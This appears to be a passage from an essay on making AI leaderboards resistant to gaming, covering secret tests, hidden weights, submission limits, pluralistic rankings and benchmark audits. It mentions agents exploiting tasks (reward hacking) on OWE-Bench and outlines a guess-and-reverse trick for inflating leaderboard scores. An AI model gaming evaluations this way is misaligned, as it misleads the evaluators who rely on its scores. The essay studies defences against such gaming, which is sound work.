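| A published test of tasks 1 and 2 | 0.71, 0.71, 0 | 0.47 |
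| A secret test, with task 3 half as likely as each of the others | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.56 |
| A secret test, with all three equally likely | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.58 |

The evaluator doesn't test task 3 in any of these cases, so the gain comes entirely from the developer's mistaken belief that the evaluator might. Secrecy therefore can't help with a task the developer doesn't know about, or one it is sure the evaluator can't test.

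The belief also wears off as developers see past tests. If there are $F$ possible tasks and the evaluator reveals $k$ of them in each of $t$ rounds, Truong and colleagues' upper limit on the harm grows in proportion to

$$\frac{kt}{kt + F}$$

With 400 possible tasks, this fraction reaches 11% after 50 rounds if the evaluator reveals one task per round, 50% if it reveals eight, and 80% if it reveals 32. But a test with few tasks is noisy. Using eight tasks instead of one cuts the random error in a score by almost two thirds.

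For secrecy to keep working, the evaluator has to find gaps in its coverage and add tests for them, perhaps by following up users' complaints. Truong and colleagues simulated an evaluator that at first could test only four of the eight skills in the MMLU-Pro data. The harm from leaked information kept growing over 200 rounds if the evaluator made no corrections to its coverage, but rose and then fell if it made them regularly. The skills came from real results, but the developers were simulated.

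New tests are expensive to set up. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to check, and they fit poorly with per-task rankings, because each table's name reveals what it covers. An evaluator that wants developers to prepare broadly could publish a combined score and keep the list of tasks secret.

### Hidden weights

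An organiser can hide how much each task counts instead of hiding the tasks themselves. The idea comes from research on pay. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018), cited by Truong and colleagues, studies an employer who doesn't tell workers how much each of their results counts towards their reward.

Whether this changes behaviour depends on the developer's attitude to risk. In the earlier example, a developer had 12 units of effort, each worth 3 points on task A or 1 point on task B. Suppose points have value in themselves, and a coin toss after the work is done decides which task counts. Each unit of effort then earns an average of 1.5 points on A or 0.5 on B, so a developer that cares only about its average result still puts all 12 units into A.

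A cautious developer would spread its effort. If it values a result of $s$ points at $\sqrt{s}$, so that each extra point matters less, it should choose the number of units on A, $a$, to maximise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{3a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{12-a}$$

The best choice is 9 units on A and 3 on B. Hidden weights therefore reduce neglect by making developers bear risk, which may put off small companies that can't withstand a bad draw. They don't reduce neglect of task C, because the coin toss can never select it.

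To keep the weights secret, the organiser would have to keep changing them. If a leaderboard publishes a model's scores of 90 and 40 on two tasks and a weighted average of 70, anyone can work out that the first task has a weight of 60%. With more tasks, they would need scores from a few more models. Changing the weights every month would keep developers uncertain about them, but models could then swap places in the ranking even if their results stayed the same.

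### Limits on repeated submissions

Developers can also learn about a test from their own scores. In the earlier example, the best of 50 sets of random guesses scored about 61% on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. A competitor can do better by reversing all the answers in each set that scores below 50%, then giving the majority answer across the sets to each question. Its public score will be about 71%, although it knows nothing about the subject.

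Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) is an early answer to this problem. According to Truong and colleagues, it applies methods for safely reusing test data to leaderboards in machine-learning competitions such as those on Kaggle. One rule of this kind is to show a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of five points, the 50 random sets would rarely produce more than two or three visible scores, so the competitor would learn very little about most of its guesses. The rule also hides small improvements from honest competitors.

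Such a rule protects one fixed set of questions. It doesn't stop a developer from learning what kind of question the test contains and training for it, which is the problem Truong and colleagues study. It also can't stop an agent from using answers it has access to.

Later proposals for voting leaderboards limit the number of entries instead. Singh and colleagues suggested a cap of three variants. In the earlier example of equally good variants, this cap would reduce the average overstatement of the winner's score from 22.5 points with 50 variants to 8.5 points. Clone-resistant ranking removes most of the benefit of extra copies without a cap.

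Competitions often use a hidden test for the final ranking. Clauday's *The leaderboards agents top don't predict the work they fail* describes an agent competition with 149 teams in which the public and hidden rankings on one track had a correlation of −0.13, so a good public rank did not help predict the hidden one. Teams may have overfitted to the public test, but the two tests may also have measured different things.

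### Rankings that represent more users

A combined ranking can serve some users badly even when nobody games it. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, proposes a condition called local stability to prevent this for large groups of users. For every $k$, no more than $1/k$ of users may prefer the same model outside the top $k$ to every model in it.

In the earlier example of a divided population, a Bradley-Terry ranking puts models a, b and c in the top three, but 40% of voters prefer f to all of them. That is more than a third, so the ranking breaks the condition. Replacing c with f fixes this.

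The paper's method first picks a few models that suit many users. It then finds the users those models serve badly, picks more models for them, and repeats this until it has enough. A simulation based on Arena data had 20 groups of users, one for each of the largest prompt categories. When users within each group had similar tastes, the ordinary ranking did not meet the condition for the top four and top five models. Two versions of the new method met it at every cutoff.

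The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simulated results. For a full ranking, the proven limit is at best about $64/k$ instead of $1/k$, so it guarantees nothing about the top 64 models. The method also requires control over which answers each user compares, and each user has to make more comparisons as $k$ grows, so an organiser couldn't simply apply it to votes it has already collected.

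Like weighted win rate, this design could reward a developer for serving one group very well instead of pleasing everyone slightly. But the paper studies representation, not how developers would respond, and local stability doesn't block copies. Suppose model a has an identical twin, and the 60% of voters who like a best split evenly between the two. Then 30% of voters prefer the twin to every model in a top four that leaves it out. That is more than a quarter, so the twin must get a place as well.

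### Audit trails

None of these designs helps if the scores are wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented SWE-bench Verified as a more reliable, human-checked version of SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task didn't ask for. The rate is probably lower among tasks that models usually solve, but these faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

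OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, since contamination can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's published examples include its own model.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in Pro's public set are broken. The best score on that set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken ones. A model can pass those if the tests are too lax, or if it guesses or remembers an unstated requirement.

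*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that organisers should publish an audit trail with every leaderboard. The trail would include audit results, any requirements hidden in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score for the cleaner part of the benchmark. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the ranking.

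Published records can reveal unintentional errors. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked two agent leaderboards without running any agents. On one, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline customer service. The grading program ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often finished without triggering it. The program graded 51% of that agent's attempts and 98% of the specialised agent's, and the leaderboard counted ungraded attempts as failures.

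When Liu graded the missing attempts, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes as long as it leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change to the database, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%. The correction therefore makes the grading equal, but it is weaker evidence that the agents are equally skilled.

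Liu also found that HAL had reported exactly double the true cost for 70 of 134 runs. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but the leaderboard still shows the original numbers. On the other leaderboard, tau2-bench, an announced correction to the grading moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Audits can also confirm a ranking. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, kept the answers and grading code where agents couldn't reach them, then reviewed all 2,912 attempts on its leaderboard. It set eight scores to zero because the agents had exploited the tasks or broken the rules, and no model's rank changed. Combining restricted access with review deals with reward hacking more directly than any aggregation rule, though the reviews cost money.

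Few research teams publish enough for such checks. In *Rollout Cards*, Liu, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories and found none that reported failed or skipped runs. They also showed that changing only the reporting rule can reverse a ranking. Results for each task are useful too. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) used them to show that none of 29 pairs of leading entries on SWE-bench Verified differed reliably.

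Publishing everything conflicts with keeping tests secret. An evaluator could release each set of tasks after retiring it, and let an independent auditor see the current set. Outsiders would find errors late, but developers couldn't train on the current tasks.

Readers may also ignore a long audit report. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists. Seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations, and those who used leaderboards distrusted them but still treated them as rough guides. Warnings are more likely to reach such readers if they appear next to the score. Liu suggests printing the share of attempts that the program graded, so the general agent's entry would have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%".
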